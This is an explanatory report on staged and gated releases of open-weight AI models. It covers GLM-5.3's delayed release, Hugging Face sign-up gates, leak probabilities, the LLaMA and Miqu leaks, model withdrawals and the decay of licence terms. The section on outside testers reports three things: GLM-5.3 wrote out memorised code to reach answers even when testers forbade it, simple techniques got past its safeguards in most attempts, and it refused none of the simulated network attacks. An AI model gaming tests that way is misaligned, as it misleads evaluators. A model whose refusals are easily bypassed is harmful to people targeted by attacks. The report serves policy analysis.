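An embargo keeps a flaw's details from the public, but the maintainers of the affected software may already know about it. Z.AI was still notifying projects at the time, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. We therefore can't tell from the 53 disclosures how many flaws had been fixed. Disclosed flaws can also stay unpatched for a long time. Anthropic (2026), which keeps a similar ledger, had disclosed 5,087 flaws to maintainers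 by 2 November and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. If Z.AI's partners got similar results, most of the flaws on its ledger were still exploitable when anyone could download a model that might find them again.

The severity of the findings is also uncertain. According to noze, the ledger lists 1,097 of them as critical or high, while My Big Plunge calls the same 1,097 "medium-to-high". GLM-5.3's share of the work is unclear too. One security company, Clouditera, submitted 56% of the findings, and groups at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted hundreds more. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists further partners, including Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and the security firm Qi An Xin. Experts reviewed and filtered the results before Z.AI counted them. noze concludes that the numbers measure a disclosure programme more than a model, which seems right.

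### What Z.AI published on 28 August

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, two weeks after the launch. The company Unsloth offered quantised versions the same day. Cornelißen (*GLM-5.3*, 2026) lists sizes from 217 gigabytes for the most heavily compressed version to 1,508 gigabytes for the uncompressed one. He calculates that a Mac Studio costing a little over €10,000 could just about load a mid-range version of 467 gigabytes. By 6 September, Hugging Face listed 37 quantised versions and three fine-tuned ones.

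Cornelißen argues that the release lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford that hardware could have paid $20 for API access. This argument has some merit, but it doesn't account for the provider's logs and bans. The hardware barrier is also lower than the file sizes suggest. noze describes a tool that runs GLM-5.2 with about 25 gigabytes of working memory by reading most of the model from disk as needed. The tool is slow, but it may well work for GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model.

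GLM-5.3's licence is close to the permissive MIT licence, with one unusual clause. A company that sells access to models as a service must pass a security review by Z.AI before using GLM-5.3 commercially if it and its affiliates together take in more than $10 billion over twelve consecutive months. Z.AI decides what the review covers and how to conduct it. The clause could give Z.AI some influence over the largest cloud companies, whose services many people would use to run the model. It doesn't cover smaller hosts or people who run the model themselves.

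Z.AI had also published a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on 27 August under the MIT licence, which has no such clause. Flash has 320 billion parameters, well under half as many as the main model, so it is easier to run.

Z.AI has published very little about the two weeks. Its model card gives detailed settings for more than a dozen benchmarks, but doesn't mention the safety evaluation, what the security partners found, or what the company changed as a result. Cornelißen takes Z.AI's word that it strengthened the model, but concludes that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved. The only public hint is in the user discussions on the Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3*, where one person complained of "More refusals than 5.2" and another wrote "Safety Maxxed to oblivion". Some users evidently ran into stricter refusals, but their complaints don't show whether the refusals came from the final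 two weeks or from earlier training, or whether they would stop an attacker.

### What outside testers found

Several outside groups have tested GLM-5.3's cyber abilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released in an assessment published on 17 September. CAISI put the model about four months behind the leading American systems, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.AI had claimed a similar improvement.

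Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it had restricted to trusted defenders about five months earlier. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The gap is 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points even if every attempt is treated as independent, so the result doesn't show that either model is better. Z.AI's own table puts GLM-5.3 far behind Mythos 5, which is consistent with this result because Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview.

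Anthropic also tried the smaller Flash model. Starting from public information about two flaws, one of them in Chrome, Flash chained them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40. Z.AI's reason for delaying the main model's weights seems to apply to Flash too, but Z.AI had released Flash's weights a day earlier.

The security company Irregular tested the published GLM-5.3 weights on 13 simulated attacks, each requiring a series of dependent steps across a network. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular reported in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that GLM-5.2 completed none of the challenges in the same suite. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

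Some of these scores should be treated with caution. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had inserted into open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which could help it spot what had changed. It repeatedly wrote out memorised code even when testers explicitly forbade this (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). CyberGym also uses well-known open-source projects, so familiarity may have raised scores there for GLM-5.3 and its competitors. Familiarity is a less convincing explanation for the results on multi-step attacks, where the model had to move between machines and recover from failures.

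Z.AI did worse in tests of the model's safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic's researchers also made a version of GLM-5.3 with weaker refusals that could still do most ordinary tasks. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells competing models and favours restricted access. But Irregular, using the official weights, saw no refusals in any of its 13 scenarios, so whatever Z.AI did to strengthen the model in August did little to stop people who asked it to attack a simulated network.

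The first of the CAISI, Anthropic, Irregular and Japanese results came out 20 days after Z.AI published GLM-5.3's weights. The results could help defenders and perhaps inform Z.AI's next release, but they came too late to affect the decision to release GLM-5.3. OpenAI's partners had the larger GPT-2 models for months before OpenAI published them, and OpenAI cited their findings when it explained its decision.

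### What two cases can establish

These two cases show what is possible, but not how often it happens. A team of two recent students outside OpenAI replicated the withheld GPT-2 model within months of its announcement and published the result. The developer of GLM-5.3 held back its best model for two weeks on safety grounds, despite being in a very competitive market, and quantised versions appeared on the same day as the weights. A frontier model now costs far more to train than GPT-2 did, so a team like that is unlikely to replicate one, though a competing company might.

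The dates alone aren't enough to tell whether a delay was a safety measure. The French company Mistral opened an API preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and said it would release the weights three weeks later, on 27 October. Z.AI's gap was a week shorter. A company can have commercial reasons for this kind of delay, such as fixing bugs or selling API access before other hosts can offer the model. A delayed release is staged only if the developer could still decide not to publish the weights.

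GLM-5.3 is a doubtful case by that standard. Z.AI announced the two-week schedule on the first day, before the evaluation was complete, and kept to it. It may have had a private list of results that would have delayed the release, but it didn't publish one. OpenAI set no date for the full GPT-2 and named the kinds of evidence it would consider. It didn't say how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders couldn't check its decision against a rule either.

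Measuring the effect of staging would require a comparison, but nobody released an equivalent model all at once in February 2019. The closest comparison is the replica from August, which anyone could download for ten weeks before OpenAI published the original. OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse in November. This suggests that the full model was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared, and that there was less harm for the delay to prevent. But ten weeks is a short time, and most people who wanted such a model may never have heard of the replica.

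Much of the evidence also comes from the developers. OpenAI chose its partners, did its own monitoring and judged the results. Z.AI chose its security partners and ran most of the benchmarks in its model card. Z.AI's headline capability claims have held up reasonably well against outside tests, but outsiders can't check its evaluation in the same way because it hasn't published results to compare with.

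It is especially hard to learn from an absence of reported misuse. Suppose five groups used a model for disinformation and each had a 10% chance of being noticed (both numbers are invented). There would be a 59% chance that all five went unnoticed. It would take 29 such groups to give a 95% chance of noticing at least one. OpenAI's report of no strong evidence of misuse therefore ruled out large-scale, careless misuse, but was much weaker evidence against misuse by a few competent groups that kept quiet.

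The same problem applies to GLM-5.3, where the outside findings come from controlled tests, not real attacks. Even a real attack might be hard to attribute to the release. In the week of the launch, before the weights were public, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. To attribute a similar future attack to the release, investigators would need to identify the model used and work out whether the attacker could have managed with an older one.

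## What do sign-up requirements ask for, and whom can they keep out?

A gated download gives the developer of an open-weight model a list of the people who downloaded it and lets the developer turn some applicants away. The list would help investigators get started if they suspected that an attacker had used the model. Both benefits depend on how carefully the developer checks what applicants say about themselves, and many gated downloads involve no checking.

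### From request to download

Hugging Face supplies the machinery for gates on its platform, and each developer chooses the settings. The process, as described in Hugging Face's *Gated models*, has five steps:

1. The developer switches on access requests for a model. Models are ungated by default.
2. A visitor logs in to a Hugging Face account and opens the model's page in a browser. The page shows a message, such as the licence terms, and a form. The visitor has to share at least a username and email address with the developer, who can add text boxes, tick boxes, dates, a list of countries and other menus.
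3. The visitor clicks a button to agree and send the request.
4. Under automatic approval, the default for gated models, the visitor gets access immediately. Under manual approval, the request waits until the developer accepts or rejects it, by hand or with a script.
5. The visitor downloads the files in the browser, or with a program that presents an access token, a string of characters tied to the account.

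Hugging Face's sample form has fields for company name, country and intended use, and a checkbox for agreeing to non-commercial use. Under automatic approval, nobody reads the form before the visitor gets the files, so a visitor could invent a company and still get the model immediately.

The developer can export a list of everyone who applied, including people it rejected. Each entry has the person's username, the name on their Hugging Face profile, their email address, and the time and status of the request.

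The developer can also revoke anyone's access at any time, without notice. A rejected user can't apply again. By October 2026 Hugging Face had added a reset option, which withdraws access but prompts the user to submit a new request. In both cases, the user can no longer download the files or later versions from the model's page. Any copy already on their computer keeps working, because running it doesn't require a token.

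Meta tries to cover this gap by contract. Under the licence for *Llama 3.1 8B*, Meta may terminate the agreement with anyone who breaches it. That person must then delete the model and stop using it, but Meta can't see whether they have complied.

The list may also undercount the people with access. Hugging Face approves only individual accounts, but the Llama licence can cover an employer. One approved employee can therefore put the files on a company server for hundreds of colleagues whose names Meta never receives.

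### The forms developers use

On Meta's *Request Access to Llama Models* page, applicants enter their legal name, date of birth, email address, country, organisation and job title. The form doesn't request proof of any of these details. Meta warns that people who don't give their organisation's full name, with all its corporate identifiers, may not get access.

Llama models on Hugging Face have a separate gate from the one on Meta's site. For Llama 3.1, visitors must log in, agree to share their contact information and review the licence and use policy. The policy prohibits many uses, including military use, espionage, weapons development and the operation of critical infrastructure. Applicants can be accepted at one gate and refused at the other. In the forum thread *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user reported getting the model through Meta's site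 after being refused on Hugging Face.

Some medical models have stricter forms. Stanford's Shah Lab requires applicants to give details such as valid ethics training, according to a post in *Gated Models*, another Hugging Face forum thread. Unlike a sentence about intended use, a training record gives a reviewer something specific to verify.

Google's own terms for its earlier Gemma models prohibited certain uses and reserved Google's right to end a user's access, according to TechWyse's *Google DeepMind Releases Gemma 4 Open Models Under Apache 2.0 License*. Google dropped these terms in 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Meta chose the same licence for Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model it published that August. The page for the compressed edition, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, has no notice asking visitors for their contact details.

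Gated models account for a small share of downloads. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for Hugging Face, studied the platform's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They labelled 2,875 heavily downloaded models, which made up about half of all downloads. Models that required people to accept conditions accounted for 2.4% of downloads in this sample in 2025, and models that also required them to share information accounted for another 1.2%. Both figures were 0.0% for the years up to 2022.

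Longpre and colleagues describe gating as on the rise, and gated models made up a larger share of downloads in 2025 than in the earlier years taken together. But models that only required people to accept conditions had a larger share in 2024, at 3.3%, than in 2025. The study ended before Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer came out, so the trend may have reversed since. These shares would also fall if people switched to ungated copies of the same models.

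### Who gets past each check

The table compares five levels of checking. The entries are judgements based on how each check works, not measured success rates.

| Check | Casual user | Person who lies | Sanctioned organisation | Researcher without an institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A click to accept terms | Gets in | Gets in | Gets in | Gets in |
| Self-declared name and affiliation | Gets in, though some won't bother | Gets in with a plausible story | Gets in unless it gives its real name | Usually gets in, but a reviewer may want an affiliation |
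| Verified email at an approved domain | Needs a work or university address | Needs an account at an approved domain | Needs a partner or member of staff with such an account | Can't get in |
| Institutional vetting | Rarely worth the effort | Needs an institution to vouch for them | Needs a front or a willing partner | Can't get in without a special route |
| Identity documents | Many won't bother | Needs a forged or borrowed document | Can send someone whose own papers raise no concern | Gets in, but gives up more privacy |

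Screening applicants by self-declared details works best on people who answer honestly. Two applicants for SAM 3, a Meta model that picks out objects in images, appealed publicly after being rejected. The user landrock0720, an independent researcher who wanted to label pictures of industrial materials, posted *Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*. Another user, hallowheart, who gave an affiliation with China's Harbin Institute of Technology and planned academic work on robots, posted *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*. Neither post mentions a reason for the rejection, so we can't tell whether affiliation played a part. If it did, a dishonest applicant could have named a different university.

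A developer can check email domains fairly easily, since it receives each applicant's address and can approve requests with a script. Confirming that the applicant controls the address provides evidence of a connection to the institution, but doesn't show what the applicant will do with the model or who else is working on the project. To avoid excluding legitimate applicants, the domain list also has to include every legitimate university, hospital and small company, which is hard for a developer that wants a worldwide audience.

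Institutional vetting is more thorough but harder to do for large numbers of users. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) puts total downloads of Gemma models at over 400 million. If just 1% of those had required a new application, and a reviewer had spent one minute on each, reading them would have taken about 67,000 hours, or nearly 40 people working full-time for a year. Proper vetting takes much longer than a minute. Vetting is therefore more realistic for a specialised biological model with a few hundred likely users than for a popular general-purpose one.

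Hugging Face's form builder has no field for uploading an identity document. A developer that wanted to check passports would have to do so elsewhere and then approve the matching Hugging Face usernames. Meta used a similar two-part process for the first release of Llama 2, which required people to request access on Meta's own website.

The clearest recent example of document checks comes from hosted models. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that when the US government barred foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not immediately verify who its users were. A new privacy policy, in effect from 8 July, lets Anthropic ask consumer users for a government identity document and a photo or video. Techzine suggested that the company might want these checks to restore the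 two models. NDTV's *Why Anthropic May Ask You For Your Government ID, Biometric Data* reports that an Anthropic employee denied any connection.

The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and a developer can't learn someone's nationality from their IP address or the country they select on a form. A passport would show nationality, but not who employs the holder or where the files will go next. If the models had been released as gated downloads, blocking new downloads would not have affected foreign users who already had the weights.

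### The Llama model built for military use

Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (November 2024) reported that institutions linked to China's People's Liberation Army had built on Llama. Six researchers from three institutions had described the work in a June 2024 paper. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. The researchers adapted Llama 2 13B, a fairly small model that was already a generation old, into a tool called ChatBIT for gathering and processing intelligence, according to the Taipei Times version of the story (2024).

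Meta's terms forbid military use, and the company rejected the allegation that chatbots built on Llama had military applications, according to Mobile World Live. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Reuters that he didn't see how anyone could keep China away from such models, because leading Chinese and American scientists collaborate too closely. Pakistan Today published a copy of the story as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, concluded more narrowly that Meta's ban on military use is difficult to enforce because people can modify a model for other purposes once they have it.

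The case shows that military researchers were willing to use Llama regardless of its terms. It doesn't show that they got past a serious identity check, because the sign-up form relies on self-declared details. A stricter check might not have stopped them either, since they could have asked a colleague at a civilian university to apply or used a copy that somebody else had already downloaded. The case came to light through the researchers' own paper, and a group that published nothing would have been much harder to find.

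ChatBIT is also weak evidence of harm. The reports describe only potential military applications, and a 13-billion-parameter model from 2023 probably gave the army little that it couldn't have got from a Chinese model.

### What the records are good for

The simplest use of a registration list is to tell people about faults. A developer that discovers a model leaks private training data, or that its files contain a security flaw, can email everyone on the list and offer a corrected version. Honest users therefore have good reason to give a working address. But the warning doesn't automatically reach people who got the model from someone else, and that group could be large. According to Longpre and colleagues, organisations that repackage models for easier use accounted for over 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025.

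A developer can also survey its users by adding a menu of intended uses to the form. The answers are easy to collect and may reveal, for example, unexpected demand from hospitals. However, they only describe what people planned when they applied, and anyone planning a forbidden use will presumably hide it by choosing an option such as "research". Meta confirms in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it can't normally see what people do with a downloaded Llama model, so it has no direct way to check their answers.

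A dated record that a named person accepted the terms makes it harder for that person to claim in a legal dispute not to have known them. The Llama 3.1 licence takes effect when someone accepts it or gets access to the model, so Meta claims to bind even people who never saw its sign-up form. To enforce the licence against them, Meta would still need to identify them, and it might have to persuade a court that they had agreed to the terms.

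The same licence allows people to redistribute the model if they pass on the licence and display "Built with Llama". It doesn't require them to register the new recipients, so the model can spread well beyond Meta's list of registered users without anyone breaking a rule.

### What registration costs

Everyone who applies gives up some privacy, including people the developer turns down. Meta tells visitors to its Llama 3.1 page that it will collect, store, process and share their information under its privacy policy. A list of applicants can also reveal who was interested in a particular model, which could matter to a journalist, a company with secret plans or a researcher studying dangerous capabilities. Requiring identity documents would increase the privacy risk. Vineet Kumar, founder of the CyberPeace Foundation, told NDTV that collecting them creates a significant concentration of sensitive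 information and raises questions about safeguards and redress.

Gates can also exclude whole countries. Meta doesn't license its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals living in the European Union or companies based there. Hugging Face lets developers block access to a gated model from EU IP addresses. These two rules don't exclude exactly the same people. Meta allows a US company to have developers in its EU office work with the models, but an IP block would stop them at the download page. An employee of a French company who applied during a trip to New York would pass the block without having a licence.

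Delay and confusion are more ordinary problems. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user asked why requests for several Llama models had gone unanswered for so long, and a reply suggested finding an ungated copy. Rejected applicants often don't know what they did wrong. In its post, the Shah Lab complained that when reviewers rejected people over mistakes in their forms, they had no working way to explain why. An ordinary rejection also prevents a second application, so a typing error could shut out a legitimate doctor until someone at the lab stepped in. The newer reset option should help if developers use it.

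These posts come from people who had a problem, so they don't show how often sign-up requirements keep out honest users. But even a low error rate matters when nearly all applicants are honest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one applicant in 10,000 intends serious harm, and that a reviewer refuses 80% of those applicants and 2% of everyone else. The reviewer would refuse about 250 honest applicants for each dangerous one. That could be reasonable for a model that helps design pathogens, if the dangerous applicant can't get it elsewhere, but it would be hard to justify for a translation model.

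### Whether a gated model can be open source

Meta's bans on particular uses and users conflict with the traditional idea of open source, that anyone may use the software for any purpose. In its FAQ entry on whether Llama is open source, Meta calls its terms a "bespoke commercial license". Many ungated models don't qualify as open source either. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which Longpre and colleagues apply, a developer must also give sufficiently detailed information about the training data. In 2025 only about 39% of downloads were of models whose training data was disclosed and available to others.

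A sign-up form is separate from the licence. One of Hugging Face's own examples combines the permissive MIT licence with a sign-up form and a block on EU visitors. People who are excluded might reasonably object to calling the model open. But the MIT licence lets anyone who gets access publish an unrestricted copy for everybody else, including people in the EU. To prevent this, a developer has to restrict redistribution in the licence itself, and then the model is no longer open source in the traditional sense.

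## How do copies escape a gate or survive a withdrawal?

A gate keeps a model's weights private only while every recipient keeps them private. Once someone publishes a copy, others can download it without asking the developer, even after the developer withdraws the model. Publishing a copy sometimes breaks the developer's rules, but some licences allow it.

### The arithmetic of a leak

Suppose a developer gives the weights to n recipients, and each independently passes on a copy with probability p. Each recipient keeps the files private with probability 1 − p, so all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

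1 − (1 − p)^n

If each recipient independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the model (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with 20 recipients, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000. A developer that wanted to keep that chance below 10% could admit at most 105 people.

The value of p also depends on how long the model has to stay secret. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the model in any one month, the chance that at least one of 100 recipients leaks it is 9.5% in the first month and about 70% over a year. A gate that only has to hold for a few weeks, while defenders patch their software, is therefore much easier to run than one that has to hold indefinitely.

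Recipients may not act independently, since they may all work under the same security rules or share a belief that the model ought to be public. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody is tempted to leak a model and a 10% chance that everyone is, in which case each recipient leaks it with probability 1%. Each recipient's average chance of leaking it is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 recipients is about 10%, not 63%. If recipients' behaviour is linked in this way, the formula overstates the chance of a first leak because it assumes independence.

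Recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak the model. Someone with a 50% chance of leaking it adds as much risk as 693 people with a 0.1% chance each. Finding and refusing a few very risky applicants can therefore reduce the risk of a leak more than halving a list of careful ones.

It can be hard to count how many people have access to a restricted model. In April 2026, Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had limited to a group of 40 companies, according to Fortune (2026). David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told the magazine that thousands of people at those companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. If each person with access had a 0.1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak would be 4% with 40 people and 95% with 3,000. The unauthorised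 access reportedly came through the systems of one of Anthropic's outside vendors, so even a complete list of the companies' staff might have missed some people with access. Mythos Preview was a hosted model, so Anthropic could still shut off access.

### Two models that leaked

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It approved researchers case by case, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* adds that government officials and members of civil society could also get access. A week later, on 3 March, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The copy spread through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single host could delete it. CyberScoop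 called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public.

The following Monday, Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process but said it would keep releasing its tools to approved researchers, Nellis reported for Reuters. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought this left LLaMA in the worst possible position, still fairly closed to the general public but open to any malicious actor who went looking for it.

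Researchers who followed the rules were also at a disadvantage. DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA* gives the example of *Alpaca*, a version of LLaMA that a Stanford team had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The team withheld Alpaca's weights while it talked with Meta, although anyone willing to use the leaked files could have fine-tuned their own version.

On 6 June 2023 two members of the U.S. Senate, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They accepted that open models help research and competition, but argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely, given how little protected it. They asked:

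- how many researchers Meta had approved, and how it had vetted them
- what it had done to prevent the model from spreading
- whether it had sent takedown notices or tracked misuse since the leak
- whether it had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own machines.

VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach". Without the number of approved researchers, which is n in the leak formula, we can learn very little about p from this case. In July, Meta widened access by releasing Llama 2, which businesses could also use, behind a sign-up form.

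The second leak was of a model made by the French company Mistral. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted it on Hugging Face as miqu-1-70b, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, as Dataconomy (2024) reported. The leaked file was a quantised version of an old model that Mistral had built from Llama 2 for what Mensch called "a few selected customers". By the formula, a leak from so few customers would be unlikely if p were 0.1% per customer. But each customer may have had many employees, and the formula should count everyone who could reach the files.

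The leaked copy matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model at the time, in most early community tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Within days, somebody had converted it back to an unquantised format, which is more convenient for further training, although the conversion can't restore the precision lost in quantisation.

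Mistral didn't demand a takedown. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", VentureBeat reported. He could probably joke about it because the model was old and Mistral had made progress since. The copy carried a watermark, which might help a company identify a leaker but didn't stop people from downloading the files.

### What withdrawals left behind

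A withdrawal is a more direct test than a leak of whether a model can be recalled. After a developer or platform takes down a model that people could download, the copies they made may or may not remain available.

| Model | Time on its original page | Why it came down | What stayed available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, a language model that Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned on posts from 4chan's politics board | Days, in June 2022 | Hugging Face objected to the harm it could do | Copies that people had already downloaded and shared elsewhere |
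| WizardLM-2, a family of language models from Microsoft researchers | About a day, in April 2024 | The team had missed a required toxicity test | Re-uploads by other users |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator published by Runway | About 22 months, from October 2022 to August 2024 | Runway gave no public reason | Re-uploads and a large number of derivatives |
| VibeVoice, Microsoft's speech generator | About two weeks, in August and September 2025 | Microsoft found people using it in ways it hadn't intended | Other people's copies of the code and weights |

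GPT-4chan is the only one of the four that the platform, not the developer, took down. Kilcher had used the model to run bots that posted thousands of messages on the board it was trained on. Hugging Face restricted access and then disabled downloads, but by then people had downloaded the model more than a thousand times.

WizardLM-2 was available for only a day before Microsoft withdrew it, the shortest time of these cases, but copies had already spread. Microsoft's researchers had released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives anyone who follows its terms an irrevocable right to copy and redistribute the files, so people were allowed to re-upload the model. Microsoft could have used the missing test to decide whether to publish, but after publication the results could only inform other people about the model they had downloaded.

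When Runway withdrew Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary users were probably the first to notice. Many programs downloaded the model automatically from Runway's page, and these stopped working until somebody pointed them to another copy. Observers suspected that Runway withdrew the model because of its training images, which came from LAION-5B. In December 2023, Stanford researchers had reported finding child sexual abuse images in that collection. Runway didn't confirm that this was the reason. If it was, the withdrawal came far too late to keep the model from people who wanted to make such images.

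Microsoft said it would keep VibeVoice's repository closed until it was confident that unintended use was no longer possible. Microsoft could apply that condition to a future version but not to the copies already on other people's computers.

All four models were well known when they were withdrawn, so they are a biased sample. People copy a model because they think it is useful, interesting or about to vanish. Withdrawing an obscure model with three downloads might remove it completely, and nobody would write about it.

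### Copies that leave the gate legally

A gate is a setting on one page of a hosting platform, and the downloaded files don't contain it. If an approved user uploads the files to a new page, that page is ungated unless the user switches on a gate there. Meta's Llama licence allows users to re-upload the files, so these copies aren't leaks in the usual sense.

This kind of copying is also much more likely than a deliberate breach. People who make quantised versions want others to use them, and a form would put some of those users off. If each of 500 approved users independently has a 1% chance of publishing an ungated version, the chance that at least one does is about 99%. For a popular model with a permissive licence, a developer should probably expect an ungated copy and treat the gate as a short delay.

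A developer could instead forbid redistribution, but it would have to define what counts as redistributing the model, which is hard. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a model's possible derivatives extend well beyond those of ordinary software. They may include fine-tuned versions, the model's outputs, other models trained on those outputs, and systems that combine several models. If the rule covered only exact copies, people could easily avoid it, but covering every derivative would extend it to people who have never had the weights.

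### How the terms disappear

The same paper analysed 500 model cards, the pages that document models on Hugging Face. Of the models, 17.8% had customised licences with rules on acceptable use, and another 3.4%, all Gemma models, had a separate use policy. Developers generally expect a model's rules to apply to its derivatives too. But fine-tuning changes the weights without attaching any terms to the result, so each new uploader has to state the terms again.

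Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*. In October 2025 they collected 2,142,823 public model pages from Hugging Face. They used metadata, model cards and page names to identify 1,033,781 links between models and the models they came from. A program then scored each licence for restrictions on harmful uses, such as surveillance or malware. On 200 licences that people had also checked, 96% of those the program flagged had such restrictions, and it flagged 91% of the licences that had them. The researchers then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 restricted models that had no parent, following them for up to ten steps.

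The share of models with visible restrictions halved every 1.31 steps from the original. If the decline were smooth, about 59% of models one step away would still show the restrictions, 35% two steps away and 20% three steps away. Llama, Mistral and Qwen models differed in the details, but all lost much of the evidence of restrictions.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether an outsider could work out from public information which terms applied to a model. A model failed if its own licence information or the information about one of its ancestors was missing, or if it combined parents with conflicting terms and its page didn't resolve the conflict. Only 38% of direct descendants passed. The share rose above 50% at some points between the second and fourth steps of descent, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh.

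The researchers call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because it is the first at which no more than 20% of models pass. If the threshold were 40%, the horizon would be the first step. The failure rate among direct descendants, already 62%, is probably the more useful result, because no policy yet works well even for the first few generations.

Licence terms can also get lost when someone merges two or more models. When a merged model had both restricted and unrestricted parents, its maker gave it a permissive licence 6.6% of the time, compared with 4.5% when all the parents with known terms were restricted. The gap is small, and differences in the models' ages may explain some of it.

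To see whether all open software has this problem, Xu and colleagues examined PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. They scored licences from 0 for permissive to 1 for strict sharing requirements. For chains starting with packages that scored 1, the average fell to 0.53 after one dependency step and 0.42 after two, then roughly levelled off. They attribute the difference to software packages listing their dependencies in a form other programs can read. The comparison is suggestive but inexact, because a package that depends on another doesn't usually contain a modified copy of it, and a requirement to share code differs from a ban on surveillance.

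The audit covers only what people wrote on the pages, not what the law requires, and a restriction can bind someone who has never seen it. The audit also excludes pages with restricted access, so it can't show how often gates disappear.

Terms are even less likely to survive when someone builds a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), which traced licences from Hugging Face to software on GitHub, found that licences written specifically for machine learning persisted in only 4.2% of cases. It recommends that developers who need their terms obeyed add contracts or gated access. A gate would at least make the first recipients read the terms, but the next uploader can leave out the gate as well as the licence.

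### What takedowns and platform rules can still do

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets copyright owners ask platforms to remove files. Platforms have good reason to respond because, as GitHub explains, following the law's procedure protects them from liability for what their users upload. On 20 March 2023, an agent for Meta sent GitHub a notice about a repository connected with LLaMA. The agent alleged that all or most of the repository's forks (copies that GitHub links to the original) infringed Meta's rights to the same extent, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

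One letter can evidently remove hundreds of copies if the platform has a record of how they are related. If people upload copies separately under new names, the owner has to find each one. A platform could search for files that exactly match the original, but this would miss quantised or fine-tuned copies because their files are different.

Uploaders can also object to a takedown by filing a counter-notice. GitHub then restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner has gone to court, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. The owner of the original LLaMA repository filed a counter-notice on 31 March 2023, denying that the material infringed any copyright. Whether copyright covers model weights is disputed, so a developer that sues to keep a copy offline risks a ruling that copyright doesn't protect the weights of its other models either.

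A contract may give the developer another basis for complaint. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses legal terms, reads Meta's Llama 3 licence as requiring users to delete derivatives as well as the original weights if Meta terminates the agreement. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that in 2026 a free-software project removed its Llama derivatives from the repositories it controlled after receiving a legal notice from Meta. Legal demands do little against anonymous accounts, and a developer that chose a permissive licence may have no breach to complain about.

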